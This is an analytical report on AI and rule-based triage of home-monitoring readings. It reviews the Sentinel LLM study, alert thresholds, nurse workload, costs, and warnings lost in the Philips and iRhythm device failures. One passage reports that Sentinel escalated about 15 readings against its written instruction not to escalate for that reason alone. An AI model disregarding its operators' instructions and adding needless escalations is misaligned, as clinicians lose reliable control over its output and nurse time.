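There were only 24 emergencies, and the system detected 23. By a standard statistical method, that result is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 79% to almost 100%. The system could therefore miss anywhere from almost no emergencies to about one in five, a large difference for anyone relying on it.

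It is also unclear how well the 500 readings represent an ordinary day. Sentinel rated 33% of them urgent or emergency. In a separate consistency test, on 100 readings drawn at random from the company's database, it gave those ratings only 10% of the time. The second set contained more weights and fewer blood pressures, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the share of true alerts in the main test may not hold for a clinic's daily readings.

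### How often clinicians disagree

Two clinicians who graded the same reading chose the same level 59.7% of the time. The three clinicians who graded each reading all agreed on 214 of the 500 readings. Each clinician graded 250 readings, and one rated 0.8% of their readings as emergencies while another rated 16%.

The clinicians weren't always consistent with themselves either. The researchers slipped 20 readings back into each clinician's list to see whether the grades would change. One nurse practitioner gave the same grade both times on 19 of the 20, and one doctor did so on 11. The average across clinicians was about 76%.

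Sentinel was more consistent. When the researchers ran it five times on each of the 100 random readings, it gave the same level every time for 83 of them. More than half of the ratings were "not an issue", a level it assigned very consistently, and it was least consistent about which readings were urgent. This consistency doesn't show that its ratings were better, because it could make the same mistake every time.

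Sentinel's average agreement with an individual clinician was 62.1%, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. This is reasonable evidence that its judgement is normal by clinical standards, but poor evidence that it is correct, because the clinicians often disagreed and can't all have been right.

Clinicians elsewhere also disagree on this scale. *Triage through telemedicine in paediatric emergency care* compared the urgency levels that doctors gave 227 children by telemedicine with those given by doctors who saw the same children in hospital. The levels matched for 67.8% of the children. The remote doctor chose a higher level for 22.0% and a lower one for 10.1%.

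Sentinel's results against the clinicians' majority were very similar: 69.4% of its ratings were the same, 22.5% were higher and 8.1% were lower. The patients and scales were different, so the match is partly coincidence. Still, a second doctor working remotely might also disagree about 30% of the time, mostly by being more cautious.

Other studies report agreement as kappa, a score that corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Two ophthalmologists in *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)* reached only 0.22 when they graded the urgency of eye problems. The researchers think narrow categories may be one reason. A similar online tool reached 0.91 against its reference standard in an earlier study with three broad categories.

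Written rules can also help. *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions* examined decisions about who should get an intensive care bed. Agreement was 0.51 when physicians set priorities by their own judgement and 0.61 when they used an algorithm.

But three clinicians could agree that a weight gain was harmless and all be wrong. *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* distinguishes whether nurses give the same patient the same triage level from whether that level predicts how urgent the case really was. Kim and colleagues measured agreement, and say that the clinicians' majority may sometimes have been mistaken.

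### Sentinel against each clinician

Scoring Sentinel against the clinicians' majority vote makes it hard to compare Sentinel with them, because each clinician helped set the standard. Kim and colleagues therefore left one clinician out of the vote at a time.

The researchers scored each of the six clinicians against colleagues who had graded the same readings. For example, when a doctor and two nurse practitioners had graded a reading, the researchers used it to score the doctor only if the two nurse practitioners agreed with each other. The level they agreed on then counted as the right answer for both the doctor and Sentinel.

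| Clinician left out | Emergencies found by the clinician | Emergencies found by Sentinel | Actionable readings found by the clinician | Actionable readings found by Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 25 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Doctor 2 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| Doctor 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 16 of 26 | 23 of 26 |
| Nurse practitioner 1 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 16 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
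| Nurse practitioner 2 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Nurse practitioner 3 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Pooled | 24 of 40 (60.0%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 107 of 154 (69.5%) | 140 of 154 (90.9%) |

Kim and colleagues' claim that Sentinel outperformed every clinician on both measures isn't quite right, because Nurse practitioner 2 found 20 of 21 actionable readings and Sentinel found 19. That nurse practitioner also overtriaged more than any other clinician, rating 33.6% of readings too high, compared with 18.9% for Sentinel.

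Nurse practitioner 2 also accounts for part of the clinicians' low score on emergencies. Without this clinician, the pooled sensitivity for emergencies rises from 60% to 72%. Nurse practitioner 2 recognised almost every actionable reading but rated only one emergency in eight as an emergency, evidently rating most of the others "urgent". Those patients' problems would not be overlooked, but they would get a call within a day instead of an hour, which could be dangerous.

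#### Why 24 emergencies became 40

The pooled row contains 40 emergencies, although the study had only 24. When all three clinicians agreed on a reading, it entered the comparison three times, once for each clinician left out. When two agreed and the third didn't, it entered once, with the dissenter left out. The totals work out only if all three clinicians agreed on 8 of the emergencies and two agreed on the other 16:

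8 × 3 + 16 × 1 = 40.

The clinicians' score is therefore 60%, or 24 correct answers out of 40. The 8 unanimous emergencies give three correct answers each, for a total of 24. Each of the 16 split emergencies gives one wrong answer, because only the clinician who disagreed is scored on it.

This is a legitimate way to estimate how often a clinician will agree with two colleagues who agree with each other, but it can't establish who was right. In the 16 split cases, the dissenting clinician counts as having missed an emergency because the other two outvoted him or her. In any case where the dissenter was right, the patient didn't need a call within the hour, and Sentinel's emergency rating was a false alarm.

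Sentinel's 97.5% and its earlier 95.8% also reflect the same single miss. The higher figure counts the unanimous emergencies three times and adds no new patients.

The same calculation is more favorable to Sentinel when applied to the 12 actionable readings it missed. All three clinicians had chosen the same level for only one of them. They disagreed on the other 11, so most of Sentinel's misses were in doubtful cases, at least judging by the clinicians' grades.

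A system can do well on this kind of test just by giving typical judgments. An individual clinician who is unusually cautious or relaxed may score lower, while a system close to the average will agree with most pairs of clinicians. *A Machine Learning Methodology for Identification and Triage of Heart Failure Exacerbations* similarly reports that algorithms trained on specialists' opinions about simulated patients came closer to a physician panel's consensus on 100 invented cases than any individual specialist did. Typical judgments are useful in a triage system, but a system can produce them without being able to predict which patients will get worse.

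#### The conditions of the test

The clinicians could take as long as they liked over each reading, but the doctors typically took 7 to 12 seconds and the nurse practitioners 24 to 28. Their screen already showed charts of the past month's measurements, the patient's diagnoses and hospital stays, summaries of recent calls, and a year of clinical notes, which is too much to read in 7 seconds. Sentinel took a median of 94.5 seconds, including the time to fetch the records.

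Kim and colleagues argue that Sentinel has the advantage because it looks things up every time and people don't. That may well be true in daily practice too, where a nurse with a long list has little time for each patient. But the clinicians knew they were grading old readings for a study. Someone responsible for a current patient might look further into a worrying weight, or ring the patient and ask. The comparison measured clinicians' quick judgments, so it may greatly understate how well they can judge readings.

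In the study, the slower clinicians didn't find more emergencies than the faster ones. Each clinician was scored on only five to nine emergencies, so this is weak evidence that more time wouldn't have helped.

AnsibleHealth funded the study, and its founder designed Sentinel and helped write the paper. All six clinicians who graded the readings are also authors. The clinicians couldn't see Sentinel's ratings, so they had no obvious way to favour it. However, these ties mean that one company chose the readings, the graders, the competing rules and the cases to publish.

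### When Sentinel rated a reading higher

Sentinel rated 105 readings as more urgent than the majority of clinicians did. One was the weight of 72.05 kg from the 87-year-old woman who had just left hospital.

Sentinel made 12 look-ups in 85 seconds. It found that the patient took a diuretic, had swollen legs and became breathless when she lay flat, all of which fit with heart failure. She had been in hospital twice recently.

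It then calculated that she had gained 5.3 to 5.9 kg in about two days, or 8 to 9% of her body weight. These figures seem to start from the bottom of her usual range, 66.75 kg. Measured from the top, the gain would be 3.3 to 3.9 kg, which is still large.

Sentinel rated the woman's case urgent rather than an emergency because she was exercising with a stable pulse and blood pressure, and her weight had risen over days instead of hours. This reasoning is sensible, and a nurse who received it would know what to ask when she called. It would be better evidence if we also knew whether the woman was retaining fluid.

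In another case, an 82-year-old woman had a blood pressure of 172/117 and a pulse of 59. The majority thought a review within two weeks was enough, but Sentinel recommended contact within the hour. Its stated reasons were that her pulse had been 111 at the previous reading, that no one had recently confirmed which drugs she was taking, and that she had heart failure, kidney disease and severe lung disease. Two doctors who re-examined the case called it an emergency.

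#### What the re-examination covered

These two doctors re-graded the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority. They worked separately at first and could see the original votes.

| Verdict | Doctor A | Doctor B | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified: at least as urgent as Sentinel's rating | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Debatable: between the majority's rating and Sentinel's | 8 | 5 | 6 |
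| True overtriage: as the majority had rated it | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues combine the first two rows and report that none of the 17 cases was a true overtriage. But in the six debatable cases, the doctors' final decision was that Sentinel had rated the reading too high, which the rest of the study counts as overtriage. By that stricter standard, the doctors upheld Sentinel's rating in 11 of the 17 cases.

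Even this is quite a strong result for readings chosen because the disagreement was large. The majority had rated nine of the 17 readings "not an issue", and neither doctor gave any of those nine that rating. The original graders seem to have missed something in these cases.

However, the two doctors read Sentinel's explanation before they decided, and a well-argued explanation can be persuasive even when it's wrong. The researchers could have measured this influence by giving the same cases to doctors who saw only the patient's record.

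The choice of cases was also one-sided. The doctors re-examined some of the readings that Sentinel had rated too high, but not the other 88 or any of the 38 that it had rated too low. Such a review could improve Sentinel's apparent record but couldn't reveal a danger it had missed. The 12 actionable readings that it failed to flag were more important to check, because under Sentinel alone those patients would not have got a call that day.

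The researchers asked two language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had produced the ratings, to look for common patterns in all 105 overtriaged readings. The largest group was 25 readings in which blood pressure had swung widely but was currently harmless. In 20 more, a measurement had been getting worse over several days, which is a better reason to call the patient.

Sentinel escalated about 15 readings from patients with complex conditions whom nobody had contacted for weeks, although the researchers had instructed it not to escalate for that reason alone. Other factors may have led to each escalation, but a clinic that gives such a system written instructions would need to check that it follows them.

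### Judging by what happened next

Hinrichs and colleagues tested their neural network against later hospital admissions, which avoided some of the problems with relying on opinions. When comparing a day that was followed by a heart failure admission within a week with a day that wasn't, the network gave the first day the higher score about 86% of the time, compared with about 73% for the rules used in the TIM-HF2 trial.

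The network's most influential input was an estimate of how likely each patient was to die within a year, based largely on information from the start of the trial. Much of its success may therefore come from identifying patients who are very ill in general. That is less useful for deciding whom to call on a particular morning, since the same people would rank near the top every day. However, the network did detect some change, as a patient's score began to climb, on average, about three weeks before an admission.

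Hinrichs and colleagues compared the network with rules, not with the doctors and nurses who read the same data. Kim and colleagues compared Sentinel with clinicians, but only on how well each agreed with other clinicians. Neither study shows whether an AI system or a clinician is better at identifying patients who will deteriorate.

Kim and colleagues considered using later events to judge who was right, but decided that this wasn't practical for isolated readings from the past. Yet they had arranged for the company's care team to follow up any reading that a reviewing clinician rated urgent or an emergency. The results don't include what those follow-ups found, which would have provided some evidence. The study also didn't measure hospital stays, deaths or the time it took to reach a patient.

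A planned study of outcomes would compare patients monitored by Sentinel with similar patients from an earlier period. Randomly assigning patients to Sentinel or to clinicians would be a better test, because other aspects of care may also change between the two periods.

Other groups have tested language models on triage, mostly with patients who already have a complaint. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several models on the records of 39,375 patients at a university emergency department. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three models graded 20 invented cases of side effects from cancer treatment. All three recognised every case in the most urgent category and made most of their errors on the less urgent ones.

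Sentinel's results were similar, with few mistakes about emergencies and many about less urgent cases. But the patients in these tests had complaints they could describe, so the tests can't show how well a model would judge readings from someone who feels fine.

There is also little evidence on whether these systems are more accurate for some groups of patients than for others. DeepRhythmAI missed fewer arrhythmias than the technicians in both men and women, but Johnson and colleagues don't break the results down by the reason for monitoring. Kim and colleagues didn't examine Sentinel's results by age, sex, race or severity of disease.

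Such a breakdown could even be misleading if the reference standard is based on opinion. If clinicians tend to underrate the readings of a particular group, an AI system that also underrates them will score well, and one that corrects the mistake will appear to overtriage.

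## How many patients should be called, and how much staff time does that take?

A nurse can't be sure which patients are about to get worse, however good her information is, so she has to decide how likely a deterioration must be before she calls. That threshold depends on *M*, the harm of missing a deterioration that a call would have prevented, and *C*, the harm of a needless call, which takes up the nurse's time and may worry the patient.

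If *p* is the probability that the patient is deteriorating, leaving her alone costs *p* × *M* on average, and calling her costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. The nurse should call when the first figure is larger than the second, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

If a missed deterioration is 20 times as bad as a needless call, the threshold for calling a patient is a 1 in 21 risk of deterioration, or about 4.8%. About 20 in 21 patients just above that threshold will turn out to be fine, but calling them is still worthwhile. The threshold would be about 17% at a ratio of 5 and 1% at a ratio of 100.

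*M* covers only the harm a call can prevent, so if calls work half the time, *M* halves and the threshold rises from 1 in 21 to 1 in 11, or about 9%. In a programme like Tele-HF, which made no measurable difference to deaths or readmissions, *M* could be so small that hardly any reading would justify a call.

### Who sets the ratio

Research can show how often deterioration leads to a hospital stay and how long a call takes, but it can't establish that a missed deterioration is 20 times as bad as a needless call. Someone has to weigh a week in hospital against ten minutes of a nurse's time and a patient's fright. Whoever sets an alert limit makes that judgement, usually without writing it down, and the software then applies it to every reading.

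*Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital in Rotterdam that monitors patients' blood pressure at home. To reduce the number of alerts, its clinicians set the limit for repeated high readings at 140/90, slightly above the treatment target of 135/85. For single readings they relied on expert opinion, because no guideline covered them.

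Sentinel's written instructions contain the judgement. Kim and colleagues quote one of the tie-breakers: "If immediate safety risk is uncertain but possible, choose EMERGENCY." This implies a high ratio, but the wording doesn't show whether it is 20 or 200. A clinic would have to work that out from the readings Sentinel flags.

The people who might set the ratio have different incentives. A company that sells triage software has reason to set it high, since a missed emergency would damage its reputation while the clinic would pay for the needless calls. A clinic short of nurses has reason to set it low. The patient bears the harm of a missed deterioration and some of the nuisance of a needless call, but other patients bear the wait that her call causes.

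The clinicians who run the service are probably best placed to choose the ratio, provided they ask patients, state it as a number and revisit it when staffing changes. They needn't use the same ratio for everyone. *M* is likely to be higher for someone who lives alone or has a transplanted lung, and a patient who finds calls distressing could reasonably ask for a higher threshold.

### The work that 1,000 readings create

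Kim and colleagues' results show how much the choice of system affects the workload. The table scales their 467 readings up to 1,000, of which a majority of clinicians would consider about 223 actionable. The fixed rule applies the same limits to everyone, and the patient-adjusted rule compares each reading with the patient's own past month.

| Per 1,000 readings | Sentinel | Fixed rule | Patient-adjusted rule |
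|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 308 | 535 | 88 |
| Flagged and actionable | 197 | 218 | 41 |
| Flagged needlessly | 111 | 317 | 47 |
| Actionable but missed | 26 | 4 | 182 |

The patient-adjusted rule creates little work because it misses four-fifths of the actionable readings. In the original 467 readings, the fixed rule raised 96 more false alarms than Sentinel but missed 10 fewer actionable readings, so it is the better of the two if a miss is more than 9.6 times as bad as a needless call.

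At a ratio of 20, the fixed rule is clearly better. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that Sentinel strikes the best balance holds only for a clinic whose ratio is below about 10, and they don't specify a ratio. The break-even point is uncertain because it depends on a difference of only ten missed readings, and the clinicians had disagreed about most of the readings Sentinel missed. Sentinel also separates emergencies from less urgent readings, whereas the fixed rule would give a nurse 535 flags with no indication of which to handle first.

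Van Steenkiste and colleagues assume that a nurse needs 5 minutes to close an alert that requires no action and 10 minutes to handle one that does. On those figures, a clinic that used the fixed rule instead of Sentinel would need about one extra hour of nurse time for each additional actionable reading it found. Many clinicians would consider that hour well used if the reading came from a patient in danger, but not if it came from a patient whose blood pressure was always slightly high.

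All these workload estimates may be too high for an ordinary day. At its rate on the randomly drawn readings, Sentinel would raise roughly 104 flags per 1,000 instead of 308.

#### What $0.34 pays for

Sentinel cost an average of $0.34 per reading, or about $370 a year for a patient who sends three readings a day. This covers only the fee for using the language model, not the nurses who deal with the flags, the patients' devices, the connection to their records, or the people who maintain the system and check it for errors.

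The fee may not be lower than the cost of having a person do the same sorting. At the typical speeds of the clinicians in the study, sorting 1,000 readings would take about two to eight hours. The $340 fee would cover a wage of about $44 an hour for the slowest clinician and about $175 an hour for the fastest. But, as Kim and colleagues point out, those times don't include gathering the information in a real clinic.

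The cost evidence for alerts from implanted heart devices is older and more extensive, but it has a similar gap. *Economic Evaluations of Algorithm-Enabled Remote Monitoring of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Daghash, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies. Several found that monitoring saved money or was good value, often because they assumed it would shorten or prevent hospital stays. Few reported how many alerts staff had to handle or how accurate the alerts were. Device manufacturers funded five of the ten studies.

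### When staff can make only so many calls

The threshold formula assumes that staff always have time for another call. Suppose that 50 patients are above the threshold of 4.8% one morning and the nurses can ring only 30. They should rank the patients by how much harm a call is likely to prevent, and call them in that order until time runs out. This means ranking by probability if *M* is the same for everyone. Otherwise, a patient with a 10% chance of a life-threatening problem should come before one with a 15% chance of a mild one.

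The risk of the last patient staff call shows how the clinic is weighing missed deteriorations against needless calls. If the 30th and last patient has a 12% chance of deteriorating, the clinic is acting as if a missed deterioration were only about seven times as bad as a needless call. If staff believe it is 20 times as bad, they think the other 20 patients should get a call too, but those patients won't. The number of patients left uncalled is a good reason to hire another nurse.

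#### Stanford's weekly list

A children's diabetes clinic at Stanford has used this approach since 2020. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they must take it and adjust the dose as their blood glucose changes. The clinic's patients wear a sensor that takes a glucose reading every five minutes, which produces far more data than staff could study for every patient. *A Quantitative Framework for Evaluating the Performance* (Kurtzig, Addala and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDE, the software that decides whose data staff look at first.

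TIDE checks each patient's past week and flags anyone who meets at least one of five criteria:

- glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for less than 65% of the time
- glucose below 70 mg/dL for more than 4% of the time
- glucose below 55 mg/dL for more than 1% of the time
- a fall of more than 15 percentage points in time spent in the 70–180 range since the previous week
- more than half of the sensor data missing.

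Diabetes educators then see a list of patients ranked by urgency. They study the glucose data, decide whether the patient's insulin needs to change and message the family through the patient's electronic record. They do this weekly for the first year after diagnosis and monthly after that. TIDE uses rules that clinicians chose, so it isn't an AI system in the sense used here, but an AI system could also supply such a ranking.

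Fixed limits and comparisons with the previous week serve different purposes. Scheinker, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithm-Enabled, Personalized Glucose Management for Type 1 Diabetes at the Population Scale*, simulated both kinds of flag on eight outside datasets covering 1,365 patients. In a typical week, a fixed limit on time in range flagged 15% of patients in the group with the lowest average glucose and 95% in the group with the highest, where it was almost useless for deciding whom to contact first.

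Flags for a worsening since the week before stayed between 12% and 22% in the same two groups. But used alone, they would miss a patient whose glucose was always too high, which is why Kim and colleagues' patient-adjusted rule missed so much.

Scheinker and colleagues also tested an early version of TIDE in the clinic for seven weeks in 2020, when it had 56 to 64 patients. An educator reviewed everyone's data and decided who should get a message. TIDE would have spared her 43% of the reviews, and it missed only two of the roughly 130 times she thought a message was appropriate.

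The paper reports this sensitivity as 99%, the average of the weekly figures. It also reports it as 242 out of 245, but 245 is the total number of flags in the weekly results, and about half of those were for patients who didn't need a message. The educator spent an average of 4.5 minutes on each flagged patient: 1.5 looking at the data, 1 updating the record and 2 writing the message. At about 35 flags a week, this takes a little over two and a half hours.

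The educators later estimated that TIDE had cut their time per patient from 3.2 minutes a week to 1.3. For 200 patients, that would be a drop from nearly 11 hours a week to just over 4. Kurtzig and colleagues haven't been able to confirm the estimate, because the software doesn't record how long anyone uses it.

#### The bottom of the list

A ranking can leave the same patients at the bottom week after week, so the Stanford team added a second list. It shows patients who haven't appeared in TIDE for more than 20 days and are among the quarter who have waited longest. An educator can message them or arrange a visit. If a patient hasn't appeared for more than 50 days, staff check whether they are still enrolled.

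Some of the highest-risk patients keep meeting the criteria but can't be reached or don't seem to benefit from the messages. Kurtzig and colleagues are considering moving them to ordinary visits every three months. This makes sense if the purpose is to prevent as much harm as possible, because a high risk doesn't justify a call that changes nothing. But a clinic should first find out why the messages fail, since a family may need an interpreter or a different kind of help.

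Waiting for patients to ask for help, the usual alternative to ranking them, also has biases. *Remote glucose monitoring is feasible for patients and providers* argues that outreach based on glucose data could be fairer, because the patients who ask for help between visits aren't always those who need it most.

### How much work real programmes create

Van Steenkiste and colleagues counted a year of alerts from 174 patients in the Rotterdam programme. The patients took 30,184 measurements, and there were 17,293 alerts. Software handled 79% of the alerts, mostly notices that a measurement was late. Nurses handled the other 3,646, grouping each patient's alerts by day.

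This left 2,101 groups of alerts. The nurses closed 77% of them without any clinical step and phoned or messaged the patient about the rest. They changed the treatment in 150 cases, or 7% of all the groups.

The paper puts the nurses' work at 6.2 minutes per patient per month. That figure spreads the work over 12 months, although patients took part for an average of about seven. For each month that a patient was monitored, the nurses spent about 11 minutes. Both figures are based on assumed times of 5 and 10 minutes per task, because nobody timed the nurses.

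Just 25 patients accounted for 45% of the work. When staff reviewed them, they found reasons to change something for 13. They could raise the alert limits for three and gave another three better instructions for taking measurements. The other seven left the programme for ordinary care because they lacked the digital skills or couldn't keep to the schedule.

#### The cost of halving the alerts

The researchers then calculated the effect of raising the limits at which a single reading triggers an alert. Raising the systolic blood-pressure limit from 170 to 180 would have removed 54% of those alerts, and raising the diastolic limit from 105 to 110 would have removed 47%. Together, the two changes would have saved the nurses about 100 hours a year.

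Van Steenkiste and colleagues consider the new limits relatively safe, because the share of alerts needing clinical action would rise by only three or four percentage points. But there would be far fewer alerts. About 550 of these alerts led to clinical action under the old limits. By the paper's percentages, only about 310 would under the new ones, so the clinic would lose about 240 alerts that had prompted a nurse to act.

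The separate alerts for repeated high readings would still have brought some of those patients to the nurses' attention. A single high blood pressure reading is rarely dangerous, so *M* may be small enough to justify the change. The decision depends on how useful the alerts between the old and new limits were. About a quarter of them had led to action. That is well above a threshold of 4.8% if the action prevented serious harm, but the threshold may be higher than a quarter if the action was a reassuring message.

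#### Heart failure and lung transplants

*Triage Heart Failure*, published by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), describes a heart failure service where alerts from implanted devices rose from 11 in June 2023 to 21 in August and 98 in November, by which time the service had 512 patients. Most of the November alerts came from unscheduled transmissions sent by patients, and 82 of the 98 needed no action.

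The service found the work "time consuming for staff with little yield". Working with the manufacturer, it wrote to patients asking them not to send extra data, which reduced transmissions. One staff member now reviews only high-risk alerts, twice a week. The service had just three heart failure admissions between June and December 2023, but the audit has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the monitoring prevented any admissions.

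At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, nurses check alerts from lung transplant patients before passing any on to the transplant team. *Implementing remote patient monitoring in lung transplant care* (El Mokahal, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) describes 116 patients who measured their breathing, weight, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen at home. The nurses passed on 470 alerts, and 128 of them (27%) changed the patient's care, usually by leading to a test, a new treatment or an earlier clinic visit.

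| Programme | What the count includes | Share that led to action |
|---|---|---|
| van Steenkiste and colleagues, blood pressure | 2,101 groups of alerts in a year, after automatic processing | 23% |
| NICE, heart failure | 98 alerts in a month, many from unscheduled transmissions | 16% |
| El Mokahal and colleagues, lung transplants | 470 alerts that nurses had already checked | 27% |

These percentages don't show which programme has the best alerts, because each programme counts alerts at a different stage. The Mayo figure would be lower if it included the alerts that the nurses dismissed. The meaning of "action" also varies, from a review by a community nurse to a hospital admission.

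A programme with a high yield can still miss too many cases. In the Mayo programme, 64 unplanned hospital admissions involved patients who had sent data in the previous week. Nurses had escalated an alert during that week for only 31 of these admissions. Lower alert thresholds might have caught some of the other 33, but would have given the nurses more alerts to check every day.

#### Fewer alerts or quicker reviews

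Better alerts could save staff time by being quicker to review or by being fewer. Cuba Gyllensten, Crundall-Goode and colleagues (2017), in *Simulated case management of home telemonitoring*, tested this with 16 clinicians, most of them heart failure nurses. Each worked through 15 simulated caseloads built from the records of 91 real patients. Half saw alerts from a simple rule, a weight gain of 2 kg in three days. The others saw alerts from a more advanced method based on trends in either weight or the electrical resistance of the chest, which falls as fluid collects.

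The advanced methods cut the average total time from 149 minutes to 80. The clinicians spent about as long on each alert (34 seconds, compared with 30 for the simple rule), so the saving came from having fewer alerts to review. These times don't include real phone calls, because the clinicians clicked a button to see the symptoms the patient had reported. On real calls, patients often want to talk about other things as well.

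The more accurate signal didn't always lead to better decisions. In earlier work, the chest measurement had detected 60% of deteriorations in advance, and the weight trend had detected 33%. But clinicians showed serious concern about only 47% of the chest alerts that came before a deterioration, compared with 79% for the weight trend. By multiplying the two figures for each method, the researchers estimated that the chest measurement would have led to a strong response in 27% of deteriorations and the weight trend in 25%.

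Only four clinicians tested each advanced method, so these percentages are rough. Still, a clinic that buys a better sensor should check that its staff know what the new signal means, or it may lose much of the benefit.

### Nights, weekends and staffing

At 11 minutes per patient per month, a nurse with 120 hours a month for alerts could look after about 650 patients like those in Rotterdam. She couldn't be on duty all the time, and she would need help with training patients, fixing devices and supervising the programme, which the 11 minutes don't include.

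Keeping one nurse available day and night means covering 168 hours a week, which takes more than four full-time staff even before holidays and illness. The cost is nearly the same whether the nurse gets two alerts a night or twenty, so it is very high for a small programme. Under van Steenkiste and colleagues' assumptions, the Rotterdam alerts took about 215 hours of work out of the 8,760 hours in a year. Keeping one nurse busy around the clock would take around 4,000 patients, which is a good reason for several clinics to share a monitoring centre.

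Most of these programmes accept delays instead. The Rotterdam nurses work office hours and deal with weekend alerts on Monday. The heart failure service checks twice a week, and Stanford's educators work from a weekly or monthly list. The next table shows how long patients would wait if alerts arrived evenly through the week and staff reviewed them at a fixed time.

| Reviews | Longest wait | Alerts that wait more than 24 hours |
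|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1 day | None |
| Monday to Friday | 3 days | 29% |
| Monday and Thursday | 4 days | 71% |
| Once a week | 7 days | 86% |

A clinic that reviews alerts only on weekdays can't promise to contact every patient with an urgent reading within 24 hours, however accurate its software is. It is even less able to meet the one-hour limit that Kim and colleagues' scheme sets for emergencies.

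Whether the delay does harm depends on the problem. Hinrichs and colleagues' network began to show a rising risk about three weeks before a heart failure admission, so waiting over a weekend may matter little when the first signs appear. It matters much more once a patient's oxygen is falling. A late call prevents less harm, which makes *M* smaller in the formula, so fewer alerts justify a call by the time someone reads them.

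There is little direct evidence on how much night and weekend cover helps, because the heart failure programmes that responded fastest also differed from the rest in other ways.

An AI system can read data at any hour for the same price, but this shortens the wait only if someone is available to respond. A clinic could have a nurse on call at weekends for emergencies alone. In the test on randomly drawn readings, Sentinel rated 3.6% as emergencies. At that rate, a clinic with 300 patients who each sent one reading a day would get about 22 emergency ratings over a weekend, each requiring contact within the hour. The rate comes from only 100 readings, so the true number could be much higher or lower, and a clinic would need to measure it before asking one nurse to cover the weekend from home.

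## How do warnings fail to reach anyone?

A correct judgement helps the patient only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A warning may pass through a wireless link, a company's server, a technician's screen and a clinic's inbox before anyone calls the patient. It can be lost at any of these points, even if no one has misjudged the patient's condition. Accuracy studies don't measure these losses, because the researchers make sure every reading reaches the reviewer.

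Small losses add up. Suppose that software recognises 95% of the readings that need action, and that each warning must then get through five steps that each work 98% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the share of these readings that lead to a call is

0.95 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.86.

Perfect software would raise this to 90%, while perfect delivery would raise it to 95%.

### The Philips heart monitor

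In Philips's Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry service, patients wear a patch that sends heart recordings to a monitoring centre. Software analyses the recordings, and technicians review the events it flags. If an event meets set criteria, the service notifies the clinician who ordered the monitoring.

According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, software used to monitor outpatients failed to pass some events to technicians between July 2022 and July 2024. Because no technician saw these events, they could be missing from clinicians' reports, and some that called for a notification never produced one.

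FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) attributes the failure to a step called "Secondary Analysis" being switched off. FDA lists the cause as "use error", which suggests a wrong setting more than defective code, though FDA can revise the listed cause until the recall ends. Philips (2025) calls it a "software configuration issue". Neither source explains who switched the step off or why.

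The lost events included episodes that an algorithm had identified as atrial fibrillation, ventricular tachycardia or heart block. Detection had worked for these episodes, but the software then failed to show them to a person.

The FDA knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault, and it gave the recall its most serious classification. These reports don't prove that the missing notifications caused the harm. Patients wore the monitor because a doctor suspected a heart rhythm problem, so some would have come to harm even with a prompt call. The true number could be higher, since a clinician who never learned of an arrhythmia had little reason to connect a later injury with the monitor.

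#### Why it could last two years

People annoyed by a false alarm may complain, but a missing alert gives them nothing to complain about, because the clinic sees exactly what it would see if the patient's heart were fine.

Most clinics also had too few patients to notice a change. The FDA's record lists about 130,000 units and 41,282 customers, or roughly three units per customer. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* identifies the units as patches. Suppose 5% of patients would normally have an event urgent enough for a notification. A clinic with three patients would then have an 86% chance of receiving no notifications even if the service worked perfectly.

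Philips was in a much better position to notice. At the same assumed rate, it would expect about 50 notifications for every 1,000 patients, and a fall to 25 would stand out. But the fault affected only some of the events, so the service kept producing reports and notifications, and the fall may have been smaller. Philips says it found the problem by following up "post market surveillance signals", meaning information about how a device performs once it is on sale, but it doesn't say what those signals were.

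#### Recovering the lost warnings

Philips wrote to its customers on 18 December 2024, about five months after the affected period ended. The FDA announced the correction on 13 January 2025, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2025).

Each clinic had to log on to a website, acknowledge the letter and choose whether Philips should reprocess the recordings of all, some or none of its patients. Philips would then post a report of any changes and email the clinic. If the reprocessing turned up an urgent or emergency event, Philips would include it in that report but wouldn't send a separate notification through the usual channels. Philips didn't contact patients, so telling them was up to the clinics.

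This procedure could lose the same warnings a second time, because a clinic that ignored the letter or chose to reprocess nothing wouldn't find out what it had missed. A call within the hour makes little sense for a recording that is months or years old, but the finding may still matter, for example if the patient has untreated atrial fibrillation.

### The iRhythm Zio AT

The Zio AT, made by iRhythm, is a patch that records the heartbeat for up to 14 days. While the patient wears the patch, it sends selected events through a small wireless unit, and technicians report the serious ones to the doctor. Afterwards the patient returns the patch, and iRhythm analyses the whole recording for a final report.

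FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023) describes a limit on the number of events the device could send. After 100 events that the patient triggered with a button, or 500 that the device detected automatically, it stopped sending events of that kind. It kept recording, so a dangerous rhythm could still appear in the final report, but by then it was too late for an urgent call.

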